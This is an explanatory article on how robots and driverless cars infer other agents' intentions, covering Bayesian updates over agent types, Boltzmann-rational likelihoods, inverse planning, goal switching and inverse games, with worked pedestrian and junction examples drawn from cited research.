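# Inferring the intent of other agents from their actions, for safety in robotics and security

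## What is intent inference, and why do robots need it?

Intent inference means working out what another agent is trying to do from its actions so far. Robots, driverless cars and guard systems need it because they share space with people and machines whose aims sensors can't measure, and because they usually have to act before those aims become obvious. The methods come from artificial intelligence, game theory, cognitive science and military analysis. Most of them keep a list of hypotheses about the other agent and update the probability of each one as the agent acts.

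Suppose a driverless car is doing 50 km/h towards a woman standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead, where there is no traffic light. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a gentle stop (3 metres per second squared) takes about 32 metres, so the car has roughly half a second to begin one. An emergency stop (7 metres per second squared) takes about 14 metres, which leaves just under two seconds. At an ordinary walking pace, the woman can be in the middle of the lane a second and a quarter after she steps off. If the car waits for her to step off and she does so late, it will be too close to stop in time. So the car has to choose a speed while she is still standing there, when she may be about to cross, waiting for a bus, or letting the car go by first.

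Knowing how pedestrians generally behave is of limited help in predicting what a particular pedestrian will do. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) collects findings from studies of real crossings, which show that people who have waited a long time accept shorter gaps in traffic, and that some people start to cross and then go back to the kerb. The same pedestrian might let one car pass and step out in front of the next. Pedestrians also have to predict what the car will do, and *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) points out that when there is no driver behind the wheel, they lose the cues that would have confirmed it.

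### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that chooses what to do, such as the woman, the car, a cyclist or a patrol robot. An action is one thing it does, such as taking a step or braking. A goal is a state of the world that the agent is trying to bring about, such as being on the far pavement. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a policy as a function that gives the action to perform in each state of the world, whereas a plan is a sequence of actions that ends in the goal.

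Intent is the goal or plan that an agent's present actions serve. A woman may have the goal of reaching the chemist's across the road this afternoon, but her intent right now may be to finish a phone call. Researchers do not all use the word this way. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, call intention an ill-defined notion and note that in the work they review it can mean a strategy, the choice of an object or a preference. A reported accuracy for "intention prediction" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the system predicted.

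"Opponent" is probably the word most likely to mislead a newcomer. It means any other agent whose aims are not the robot's own, hostile or not. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), Albrecht and Stone explain that much of the early work dealt with competitive games such as chess, and the term "opponent modelling" stuck. The economist John Harsanyi used the word just as broadly in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), where the opponent in his running example is a rival firm setting its prices. The woman at the kerb is the car's opponent in this sense, although neither would gain from a collision.

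An adversary is an opponent that gains from the robot's failure or from harm to what the robot guards, such as an intruder who wants a patrol robot to look the other way. A driver competing with the robot for the same gap on a motorway slip road is not an adversary, because a crash would harm that driver too. The distinction affects how far the robot can trust actions as evidence of intent, because an adversary has a reason to mislead it and a pedestrian ordinarily does not.

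A type is a hypothesis that specifies how another agent behaves. Albrecht and Stone define it as a complete model, which assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next, given everything observed so far. For the woman, the types might be "crosser", "bus passenger" and "bystander". Types can also be coarser (pedestrian or cyclist) or describe character (patient or impatient). "Belief" here means the robot's probability distribution over the types it considers, say 50% crosser, 40% bus passenger and 10% bystander.

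Three further terms describe how a belief changes. The prior is the belief before the latest action; next to a bus stop at rush hour, "bus passenger" should start high. The likelihood is how probable the action would be if a given type were true. Combining the two gives the posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next action. (Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic.)

Suppose the woman looks up the road at the oncoming traffic. People do that before they cross, but also while waiting for a bus, so the car should barely update its belief. If she then puts her phone away and turns to face the opposite kerb, the car should update its belief a good deal, because someone waiting for a bus would seldom do that. An action is informative only to the extent that one type of person is more likely to take it than another, so even an action that looks dramatic can be uninformative.

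Albrecht and Stone observe that when the list includes the true type, or one close to it, the belief often identifies that type after only a few actions. This speed is the main attraction of reasoning over ready-made types instead of learning each stranger's behaviour from scratch. The drawback is that the result depends on the choices of whoever wrote the list. Hoffman and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the assumed priors and to the researcher's other modelling decisions.

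### Doing, wanting and going

The woman's activity is what she is doing now, her intent is what she wants, and her trajectory determines where she will be in three seconds. Papers and products regularly call one of these by another's name.

A person at a bus stop steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming, and will then step back. A system that relies on her trajectory may well conclude that she is crossing. This example comes from *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), which distinguishes a pedestrian's objective from the immediate action and the path of motion. The paper is more careful than most about this distinction and predicts only the action, on the grounds that a camera on the car does not supply the context needed to infer intent.

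Some recent work still confuses intent with activity. *GRAVA* (2026), a paper on the link between reasoning and action in automated driving, includes question-and-answer data about a pedestrian near a junction where the car plans to turn right. In answer to a question about the pedestrian's current intention, the data say that the pedestrian is walking over the crosswalk, which is an activity. The data also give the pedestrian's distance from the car as 21.9 metres and walking speed as 1.37 metres per second, so a simple forecast puts the pedestrian about four metres further along in three seconds. These details cover activity and trajectory, but not why the pedestrian is there or whether they would stop for a turning car.

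People do not always do what they intend. *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) gives counts for 1,842 pedestrians filmed in traffic. Of these, 519 intended to cross and did, 894 intended to cross but did not, and 429 did not intend to cross. So 63% of those who intended to cross did not do so. Intentions cannot be filmed, so the labels record human judgements of what the pedestrians wanted, collected in a large experiment with human subjects that is described in the accompanying paper, *PIE* (2019).

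Older observations suggest why so many people who want to cross end up not crossing. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) found that turning the head towards traffic is a strong sign of wanting to cross but does not always lead to a crossing. People who wanted to cross were less likely to do so where there was no marked crossing. Where there was no traffic signal, most of those who crossed did so after the driver had slowed or stopped. Actions therefore have causes other than intent, including the car's own behaviour.

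*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) distinguishes a pedestrian's intention to cross from the act of crossing. Intention is a present state of mind that cannot be seen, while crossing is a visible event that may happen later. The paper also covers risk, meaning whether the crossing would put the pedestrian in the car's way. Someone who crosses well ahead of a slow car intends to cross and does so, but the car doesn't need to do anything.

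It is reasonable to ask why the car should infer intent, since collisions depend on where bodies are and it could just predict positions. Much of robotics takes this approach. According to Hoffman and colleagues, robots that move among people mostly rely on momentary predictions of motion and rarely infer higher-level intent.

But the kerb is close to the worst case for this approach. The woman's speed is zero, and projecting that forward predicts that she will stay put. A better prediction has to use her posture, the bus stop, the crossing or the time she has waited, which help mainly by suggesting what she wants. Rasouli and colleagues provided some experimental support for this in 2019, when they reported that adding estimated intention to observed motion improved their forecasts of pedestrians' paths.

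Their intention estimates were themselves modest, though. The model was right 79% of the time, and on the dataset's overall counts a rule that always answered "intends to cross" would be right for about 77% of the pedestrians. (The mix in the test portion may differ, so the comparison is rough.)

The need to infer intent is clearer in a workshop. Hoffman and colleagues describe a person who places car parts for a robot to weld. The robot can wait for each part to arrive, or it can infer which stage of the assembly the person has in mind and prepare for the next one. It could not identify that stage just by predicting the path of the person's hand. Some systems combine the two kinds of prediction, either by inferring the goal to forecast the movement or by classifying the movement to infer the goal.

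### Where the ideas came from

In "fictitious play", an early method from game theory that Albrecht and Stone trace to George Brown in 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each move as often as in the past. A player doesn't need to consider what the other wants, but does need a record of the other's past moves, and the car has no such record for the woman at the kerb.

Harsanyi's three-part paper, published in 1967 and 1968, addressed a different problem: how to analyze games in which players lack information about each other. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, each has to guess the other's costs, then the other's guess about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi imagined that chance draws each player from a population of possible types, where a type specifies what the player stands to gain and what the player knows. Each player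 sees its own type and otherwise knows only the probabilities governing the draw. This replaces the endless chain of guesses with one probability distribution, which ordinary game theory can handle. Robots that keep a belief over types use a descendant of this method.

Artificial intelligence researchers called this work plan recognition. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a system meant as a psychological theory of how people understand what somebody else is doing. It handled one actor at a time, inferring the actor's goal and organising the observed actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of planning, and complained that nearly all earlier work had addressed particular domains, such as understanding stories or helping computer users.

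Early programs matched an agent's actions against a library of prewritten plans. According to Freedman and Zilberstein, later programs used a planner and a general model of the world to find which goals would explain the actions. This let programmers add a new goal without writing every plan that might lead to it.

Cognitive scientists reached much the same idea by studying people. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs the other way, an observer might wonder whether she changed her mind or had just posted a letter. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers answer such questions by assuming that people pursue their goals reasonably efficiently, then working out which goal would make the behaviour reasonable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described this assumption in words, and experiments had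 shown that infants make something like it before they can talk.

Baker and colleagues added a probabilistic model and tested it. They showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and found that inverse planning gave a good quantitative account of the goals people attributed to the figures. The model assumed that each figure could see everything around it, which may not hold for someone stepping out from behind a parked van.

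Military analysts had a more pressing need to infer intent. Azarewicz and colleagues (1986), in *Plan Recognition for Airborne Tactical Decision Making*, surveyed the civilian work and built a prototype to interpret the activities of enemy craft such as aircraft and ships. Defence researchers also divided the processing of sensor data into levels, from raw signals up to threat assessment, a scheme that Kadar, Bosse and colleagues (2008) date to 1987 in *Results from levels 2/3 fusion implementations*.

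*A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) adopts a definition from forensic analysis in which a threat is the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Taken literally, this means there is no threat if any one of them is missing. A lorry driver at the gate of a power station has the capability and the opportunity to ram it every working day, so the assessment depends on intent, the only one of the three factors that cameras and radar cannot measure.

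### Collision and paralysis

A robot can hit someone by relying too heavily on a wrong inference about their intent. Suppose a self-driving car assigns a 95% probability that a woman at the kerb is waiting for a bus, so it keeps its speed, and she steps into the road. The estimate may still have been reasonable, since if it were right, one in twenty such people would step out. A car therefore cannot simply act on the most probable intent.

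A robot that guards against everything other agents might do can also become too cautious to be useful. Anybody on a pavement could jump into the road at any moment, and a car that fully allowed for this would crawl past every pedestrian. If a car had stopped for each of the 1,842 people in the dataset of Rasouli and colleagues, 1,323 of those stops would have been for people who did not cross when the data were recorded. Some of them would surely have crossed if a car had stopped, so not all of those stops would have been wasted. Chess programmers met a milder version of the problem, because their standard method was to plan against an opponent who never errs. Albrecht and Stone recount how researchers came to see that real players have limitations, and that a program that takes these into account can do better than one prepared only for the worst.

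That last complication also means that cautious driving can change what a pedestrian does, because pedestrians treat a car's speed as a signal. According to the studies collected in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, when a vehicle stops further back from a crossing, people are more inclined to think it is giving way, and they start to walk. A car may brake early only because it is uncertain, detect no movement, and speed up again just as the woman takes the braking as a sign that she can cross.

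## How is a belief about intent computed from observed actions?

A robot applies Bayes' rule every time the other agent acts. It multiplies the old probability of each type by the likelihood of the action under that type, and then rescales the results:

b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) × b(θ) ÷ N

Here θ (theta) is one of the types on the robot's list, b(θ) is the prior probability of that type, and b′(θ) is its posterior probability. The letter a is the action, and s is the state in which the agent took it, such as a pedestrian's position and distance from the kerb. The likelihood P(a | s, θ) is the probability that an agent of type θ takes action a in state s. N is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the types, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

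A Bayes filter applies this rule after each observation. If the agent's next action depends only on its type and the present state, the robot can discard the earlier observations, because its current belief already contains all the information they gave about the agent's type.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a robot that cooks alongside a person. The robot starts with every dish equally probable. A person can take the ingredients for an omelette in several orders, so the likelihood for "omelette" is an average over several policies that all end in one.

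A robot can also combine different types of evidence. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) multiplies two likelihoods at each update, one for the motion that a remote operator commands and one for where the operator is looking. Multiplying them is correct only if the two are independent given the goal. If the operator's eyes follow the arm, the gaze mostly repeats the evidence from the motion, and the estimated probability of a goal rises too fast. The same error can occur with one type of evidence, as when a man takes three steps towards the kerb to avoid a puddle and the filter treats each step as independent evidence of his intent.

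The likelihood model has to give some probability to actions that don't serve the goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a cook making soup who picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going back to the cooking. A program that requires every action to fit the goal would rule out soup when the cook picks up the plate. In a Bayes filter with a fixed goal, a likelihood of zero would rule it out permanently, because multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero.

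### From values to probabilities

Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihoods. The usual source is the Boltzmann-rational model, which *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes as widely used where a person and a robot share control of a machine:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(a, s, θ)) ÷ Z

Q(a, s, θ) is the value of the action to an agent of type θ, normally including what the agent can achieve afterwards. exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Z is the sum of exp(β × Q) over every action the agent could have taken, and it makes their probabilities add up to one. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, an action's value is how much it reduces the distance to the goal, minus a penalty for effort.

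The remaining symbol, β (beta), is the rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random among the available moves, whatever its intent. As β approaches infinity, the agent always takes the best move (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*). At values in between, the agent usually does what serves its goal, but not always.

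### A pedestrian, step by step

Suppose a driverless car models a man walking along the pavement as one of two types: a crosser, who means to cross the road, or a non-crosser, who means to stay on the pavement. The prior probabilities are 0.2 for a crosser and 0.8 for a non-crosser. At each step the man can go along the pavement or towards the kerb. A step along the pavement has value 0 for both types. A step towards the kerb has value +1 for a crosser and −1 for a non-crosser.

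With β = 1, a crosser steps towards the kerb with probability e ÷ (e + 1), or 0.73, and a non-crosser does so with probability 0.27. The man takes one step towards the kerb. Likelihood times prior is 0.73 × 0.2, or 0.146, for "cross" and 0.27 × 0.8, or about 0.215, for "stay". These add up to about 0.361, so the belief in crossing rises from 0.2 to 0.146 ÷ 0.361, which is 0.40.

Odds make the pattern easier to see. The odds of crossing start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each step towards the kerb multiplies them by the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.73 ÷ 0.27, which is e before rounding. After two steps towards the kerb, the odds are 1.85 and the belief is about 0.65; after three, they are 5.02 and 0.83. A step along the pavement divides the odds by e, so it cancels one step towards the kerb.

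For other values of β, each step towards the kerb multiplies the odds by exp(β). With β = 3, this factor is about 20, so a single step raises the belief to 0.83.

| Assumed β | Belief in crossing after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The man's steps are the same in every row, and only β, the engineer's assumption about how purposefully people walk, changes. It determines how quickly the robot becomes sure. If the car brakes when its belief passes 0.8, it will brake after one step with β = 3 and after three steps with β = 1. At two steps a second, the difference is one second, in which a car doing 50 km/h covers 14 metres.

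Setting β too high can be unsafe. Suppose that pedestrians behave as the model with β = 1 predicts, but the car assumes β = 3. Of the people who take one step towards the kerb, 40% mean to cross, but the car's belief would be 83% for each of them, so most of its braking would be for people who were staying on the pavement. The car would also lower its belief too far when someone took one step along the pavement, from 0.2 to about 0.01, when the correct figure is 0.08.

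### Where β comes from

Researchers usually fit β to recorded behaviour. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) fitted it to 1,968 computer cursor paths with known goals, and the best value was 10.0. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) fitted it to data from a pilot experiment in which people steered a robot arm, and got 0.045.

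β multiplies a value, so its size depends on the units of that value. If an engineer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, every Q becomes a hundred times larger, and β has to become a hundred times smaller to give the same probabilities. A β two hundred times larger for moving a cursor than for steering an arm therefore doesn't mean that people moving the cursor are two hundred times as rational. A published β is useless without its value function, and engineers can't simply reuse it on another robot. Jain and Argall also expected β to differ between people, and planned to tune it for each user.

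### Inverse planning

Inverse planning uses a planner to compute the values that were given in the pedestrian example. For each candidate goal, the robot works out how an agent with that goal should act, which gives a value for every action. The Boltzmann-rational model turns these values into likelihoods, and the robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each goal is from the observed action.

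The maze experiments of Baker and colleagues show that people infer a goal from the earlier route as well as the current direction of travel. Sixteen people watched 99 short animations, each with three marked goals and a wall, and rated how likely each goal was when the clip stopped. The model penalizes each step by its length until the figure arrives, so a rational figure takes the shortest path. When the figure walked around a wall that had a gap, viewers gave a lower rating to the goal for which the gap would have been a shortcut. At a point where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well, viewers rated one nearly twice as likely as the other because of the figure's earlier route.

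Inverse planning reproduced that judgement, but a simple rule that considered only the latest step did not. Over all the clips, though, the simple rule's correlation with the viewers' ratings was 0.96, nearly as high as the 0.97 for the best version of inverse planning. Most of the paths were easy, and the models differed on the few that were not. These correlations measure agreement with the viewers, not how often the models or the viewers would be right about a real person's goal.

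### When the goal changes

The pedestrian example assumes that the man never changes his mind. A filter with this assumption gives every past step equal weight, so it can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose he takes ten steps along the pavement and then turns towards the kerb. With β = 1, the ten steps have divided the odds of crossing by e¹⁰, and it takes twelve steps towards the kerb to bring the belief that he will cross above one half, by which time he would be across the road.

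The remedy is to allow a small probability that the goal changes between actions. Suppose it is 5% per step, so that a pedestrian keeps a goal for twenty steps on average. Before each new observation, the robot moves 5% of the probability of each goal to the other. If the belief in crossing is 0.83, it falls to 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.17, or about 0.80. This small correction stops old evidence from piling up. In the example of the man who turns after ten steps, the belief now passes one half at the third step towards the kerb instead of the twelfth.

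The drawback is that, with these numbers, the belief can never rise above about 0.97, however long the man keeps walking towards the kerb.

Baker and colleagues found that their model matched human judgement much better when it allowed the goal to switch. Without switching, the correlation with viewers' ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.82. The fixed-goal model also needed a much lower β to fit the ratings, 0.5 instead of 2.0, because it could account for a change of direction only as erratic movement. In a second experiment, viewers saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 with switching and 0.57 without.

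Jain and Argall tested the idea on a robot arm. Twelve novices steered it towards objects with a joystick, sometimes changing target on the way, while several programs tried to infer the target. The program that treated the goal as fixed was generally the quickest to find it, but after a change of target it was often wrong with high confidence. On those trials, a recursive filter with a 10% switching probability scored significantly better under a measure that penalises confident errors heavily. The two programs did not differ significantly in the share of time they were right. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of allowing for switches, because the better-scoring program differed in having a Boltzmann-rational model of the joystick commands.

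In the same study, participants watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements and inferred the target themselves. The filter was right more often than they were, partly because people preferred to say they were not sure. Jain and Argall point out that help towards the wrong object can be worse than no help. Their robot therefore assisted only when the probability of the most likely goal was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of the next most likely.

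### Judging goals by the cost of plans

Steps towards a kerb are easy to score one at a time. But many intents involve long sequences of actions, only some of which the observer sees, and scoring whole plans is then easier. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to score plans with ordinary planning software. Their earlier method kept a goal only if the observed actions belonged to a best possible plan for it, so one wasted move could eliminate the true goal.

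The 2010 method runs the planner twice for each goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in the right order. The second finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without including them. If Δ (delta) is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the observations is

P(observations | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

A large Δ means that the observed actions were an inefficient way to reach the goal, so the goal becomes less probable. A negative Δ means that reaching the goal without those actions would have cost more.

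In one of the paper's examples, a walker on a grid takes a crooked route to one of six possible goals, A to F. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move 1.41. After six moves, the shortest route to goal A that includes the observed moves has length 11.24, and the shortest that does not has length 8.07, so the difference, Δ, is 3.17. For goal C, Δ is 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, which makes C about seven and a half times as probable as A if the two were equally probable at the start. The walker was heading for E, which was clearly the most probable goal by the eleventh move. The earlier method would have eliminated all six goals, because the route was not the shortest one to any of them.

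Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, a hacker attacks a set of servers, and the program must infer which combination of break-in, vandalism and theft the hacker is after, from an average of 15 possibilities. Given only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the program always ranked the true goal as most probable, though an average of 1.8 goals shared first place. Given half or more of the actions, it ranked only the true goal first. But the simulated hackers followed optimal plans, which the method treats as the most likely behaviour. A real intruder might take a detour, either out of ignorance or on purpose.

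Exact planning was slow, taking between 20 and 35 minutes for each problem in a puzzle with 20 possible goals. A quick planner that accepted the first plan it found needed under a minute, but with a tenth of the actions visible it never ranked the true goal first. The method also assumes that the effect of every action is certain and that the observer knows the complete starting situation. It considers only the best plan of each kind, so if a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of one half where one quarter would be right. The averaging that Ghose and colleagues use for omelettes avoids this error, but it requires someone to list the ways to make an omelette.

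The approach is still in use. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) builds on it and notes that the approach assumes the agent is rational.

### Goals with conditions

The intent "reach the kerb" involves a single destination, but a delivery robot might have to visit two loading bays in either order and keep out of a third area. Its path will look irrational to an observer who considers only one destination at a time. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan express such intents in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always". The delivery robot's intent becomes "eventually bay 1, and eventually bay 2, and always outside area 3".

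The program generates the hypotheses itself. With five marked regions on a map, each either to visit or to avoid, there are 2⁵ = 32 formulas. For each formula, the program computes the shortest path that would satisfy it, and the Boltzmann-rational model turns path lengths into likelihoods. After each update, the program keeps 70% of the belief and spreads the other 30% evenly over all 32 hypotheses, so even a hypothesis with probability 1 would drop to 0.71. Forgetting this much suits short-term forecasts better than lasting judgements about an agent's intent.

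They tested forecasts of position on simulated robots and on 277 recorded stretches of people walking around a room. A forecast counted as right if it gave at least 1% probability to the map cell where the robot or person ended up. This standard is lenient because up to a hundred cells can meet it at once. Forecasts ten steps ahead met it nearly 70% of the time, with comparable results for people and simulated robots.

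Yoon and Sankaranarayanan restricted the formulas for intents to ones that a finite path can satisfy or violate, because some intents cannot be confirmed or ruled out in any finite period of observation. For example, a guard who intends to keep returning to a gate forever may take any length of time before the first visit.

### Learning β while watching

All these methods need a value of β before they start, and a stranger's β is unknown. One answer is to treat it as part of the type. Albrecht and Stone note that a type can contain continuous parameters, in which case the robot keeps a belief over their values as well. In the pedestrian example, the types would then include "crosser who walks purposefully" and "crosser who dawdles". (A low estimate of β can also serve as a warning that the model itself is failing.)

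*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) combines this with changing goals. "Unknown kinematics" means the observer doesn't know how the target moves, for example whether it walks steadily or wanders. The paper represents this with a single number, α, which plays the same role as β. The probability of a move falls exponentially with α times the extra distance the move adds to the shortest path. The program keeps a belief over α for each possible goal, and updates its beliefs about the goals and α together. To forecast a path, it simulates many possible futures and divides them among the goals in proportion to its current belief in each. Unlike predictors that learn from recorded paths, it needs no training data.

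Two simulated cases show the effect of fixing α at the wrong value. In one, the target was purposeful (α of 50) and the observer assumed 10. The forecasts were too vague, stayed too close to the target's present position, and were slow to follow a change of goal. In the other, the target wandered more (α of 20) and the observer assumed 80. The forecasts were confident but could differ greatly from one time step to the next.

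The main test used 500 random simulated paths. On each path, the target changed its goal twice, and its α changed each time too, although the method assumes a constant α. The full method had an average forecast error of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for an older method with a fixed goal and a fixed α. The average probability assigned to the true goal rose from 0.10 to 0.23.

Surprisingly, each improvement by itself made the forecasts worse than the old method's, with an error of 0.42 for learning α and 0.54 for goal switching. Learning α alone probably did worse because a program with a fixed goal can fit a change of direction only by treating the target as erratic, much as the fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues did. Adding only one of the two features may therefore reduce accuracy.

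A probability of 0.23 on the true goal is also low in absolute terms. It can still be the highest probability when many candidate goals are spaced along the edge of the map, but a robot should not act as though the goal were certain. Yin and colleagues then ran eight trials with real machines, four with a drone and four with a four-legged robot, in an area of 4.8 by 3.6 metres. They report that the program consistently identified the current goal, and it made about 270 updates a second. The machines tried to go straight to each goal, which is the behaviour the model handles best, and none of the trials tracked a person.

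### What watching cannot settle

If two goals make an action equally probable, observing that action multiplies the probabilities of both goals by the same number, so the ratio between them does not change. This holds for any β and any number of such observations.

Suppose the car adds a third type to the pedestrian example, a man who will wait for a bus at the kerb. Let the priors be 0.2 for crossing, 0.2 for the bus and 0.6 for staying back from the kerb. The crossing and bus types walk to the kerb in the same way. After three steps with β = 1, the belief is about 0.47 for crossing, 0.47 for the bus and 0.07 for staying back. More steps can bring the belief in staying back close to zero, but the belief in crossing can never exceed one half. With only the two original types, the belief in crossing was 0.83 after the same three steps.

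Ghose and colleagues give similar examples from shared work. Assembling a chair begins much like assembling a stool, and pancakes and muffins both start with mixing a batter. A robot that only watches may stay uncertain for much of the task. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows how late a goal can become clear. Its benchmark model combines a Boltzmann likelihood that matches how the simulated agents actually move with a prior based on where they have gone before. The model identifies the right goal 34.8% of the time given half of the path, and 67.7% given 90%. The paper treats this as roughly the best accuracy possible from the paths alone.

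Uncertainty about an agent's goal does not always matter, because as long as two goals call for the same actions, they give the same forecast. In one of Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's examples, the program could not determine which of several regions a robot was heading for, but correctly predicted that it was about to turn right. Albrecht and Stone cite a related 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer on players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies in a repeated game. If the players give some probability to everything that can really happen, their predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the truth, although they may never learn why the others act as they do.

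A robot may have to prepare before a person's actions show which goal they are pursuing. If the person could be making either of two dishes that need flour, a kitchen robot can fetch the flour for both, but it has to choose between a frying pan and a muffin tin. Similarly, a pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a bus. A car may not be able to tell which until the pedestrian steps off the kerb, when it may be too late to stop.

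Ghose and colleagues use the term "critical decision points" for states where different goals lead to different actions. The robot finds them by measuring how much the predicted next actions differ for each pair of goals and adding up the differences. The total is low while someone is mixing batter and high when they are about to reach for either a pan or a tin. The robot then chooses its own actions partly to bring the person to such a point sooner. In a cooking task and hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods.

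## What changes when the other agent reacts to the robot?

The likelihoods used so far, P(a | s, θ), depend on the state of the road and the other agent's type. They leave out what the robot has just done, which may be the real reason for the other agent's action.

Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction while another driver approaches from the side. The car's model has two types of driver, those who mean to stop before the junction, perhaps to let out a passenger, and those who mean to carry on. The first type has a prior probability of 0.2. On an empty road, a driver who means to stop would brake at this point with probability 0.8, and one who means to carry on would brake with probability 0.1. When the driver brakes, the probability that they mean to stop rises to 0.67.

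But suppose the car had sped up a moment earlier. Nearly everyone brakes when a car is speeding towards the same junction, so the two likelihoods should be more like 0.9 and 0.8, and the belief should rise only to 0.22. A car that ignores its own effect on the driver will mistake someone who braked to avoid it for someone who wanted to stop. If the car then slows down, the driver will carry on into the junction.

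A car can also get stuck. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) recounts an incident, reported by the driverless-car company Waymo, in which one of its cars waited indefinitely at a junction. Drivers on the other road never came to a complete stop, and the car took this to mean that they wanted to go first. They may have kept rolling because the car was not moving.

Including the robot's latest action in the likelihood, as the second pair of probabilities does, is an incomplete remedy, because drivers also slow down for what they expect a car to do next, and the car chooses its next move by predicting what they will do. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes merging and crossing junctions as reciprocal interactions, in which each vehicle influences and responds to the other, and notes that basic knowledge of how these interactions unfold is lacking.

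### Cars as players in a game

Game theory deals with this circularity by solving for everyone's behaviour at once. A game here is any situation in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose two cars reach a narrow crossing together, and each can go or give way. If one goes and the other gives way, the first has no penalty and the second has a penalty of 2. If both give way, they waste time, and each has a penalty of 3. If both go, they collide, and each has a penalty of 100. Each car's best reply is therefore to give way if the other goes and to go if the other gives way.

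A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. This game has two, one for each car going first (leaving aside the case where the cars choose at random). The costs don't determine which one the drivers will settle on, so two polite drivers can easily both stop and then both start.

In a dynamic game, which plays out over time, each agent chooses a whole trajectory and has a cost function that adds up everything it wants to avoid. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, gave each of two cars at a junction this cost:

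J = Σ [ D² + 0.1 × u² + 400 × max(0, m − d)³ ]

The sum runs over a planning horizon of 15 time steps. D is the car's distance from its goal, u is the size of its control inputs (acceleration and steering), d is the distance between the cars, and m is the minimum distance they prefer to keep. The last term is zero until the cars are closer than m, then rises steeply. Because d depends on both trajectories, the trajectory that minimises one car's cost depends on what the other car does.

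A numerical solver looks for an equilibrium, a pair of trajectories where neither car could lower its cost by changing its own trajectory alone. The robot uses the other car's trajectory as its prediction and its own as its plan. It carries out the first step of the plan, then solves the game again from the new positions.

### The inverse game

To solve the game, the robot needs the other driver's cost function, but it doesn't know where that driver is going. An inverse game infers the unknown parts of the cost function from the observed motion. The type θ is now a set of numbers in that function, such as the coordinates of the goal, a preferred speed or a target lane. The robot guesses θ, solves the game for that guess, and compares the resulting trajectories with the observed ones. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats.

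This is inverse planning with the planner replaced by a game solver. It can explain why the driver braked for the car, because braking can be part of the equilibrium even when the driver's goal is well beyond the junction.

The usual way to choose θ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed motion most probable. This gives a single value, called a point estimate, without showing how many others fit nearly as well. For example, an oncoming driver who will turn left across the robot's path may look much like one who will go straight until they reach the junction. In one of the trials that Liu and colleagues examined, a large area of possible goals explained the motion about equally well. The maximum-likelihood program picked a goal straight ahead, and the robot drove on as if that goal were certain. By the time the driver turned, the robot could no longer avoid a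 collision.

A posterior over θ would have kept both possibilities open, but exact Bayesian updating is impractical here. The goal can be anywhere in a continuous area, so the N in Bayes' rule becomes an integral, and evaluating the likelihood at each point requires solving a game. The prior is usually unknown too. Some earlier programs tracked a large set of candidate values and solved a game for each one at every update, which is slow. Another approach solved fewer games but could represent only beliefs with a single peak, so it could not represent "left or straight on, but nothing in between", which has two peaks.

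### Learning the posterior in advance

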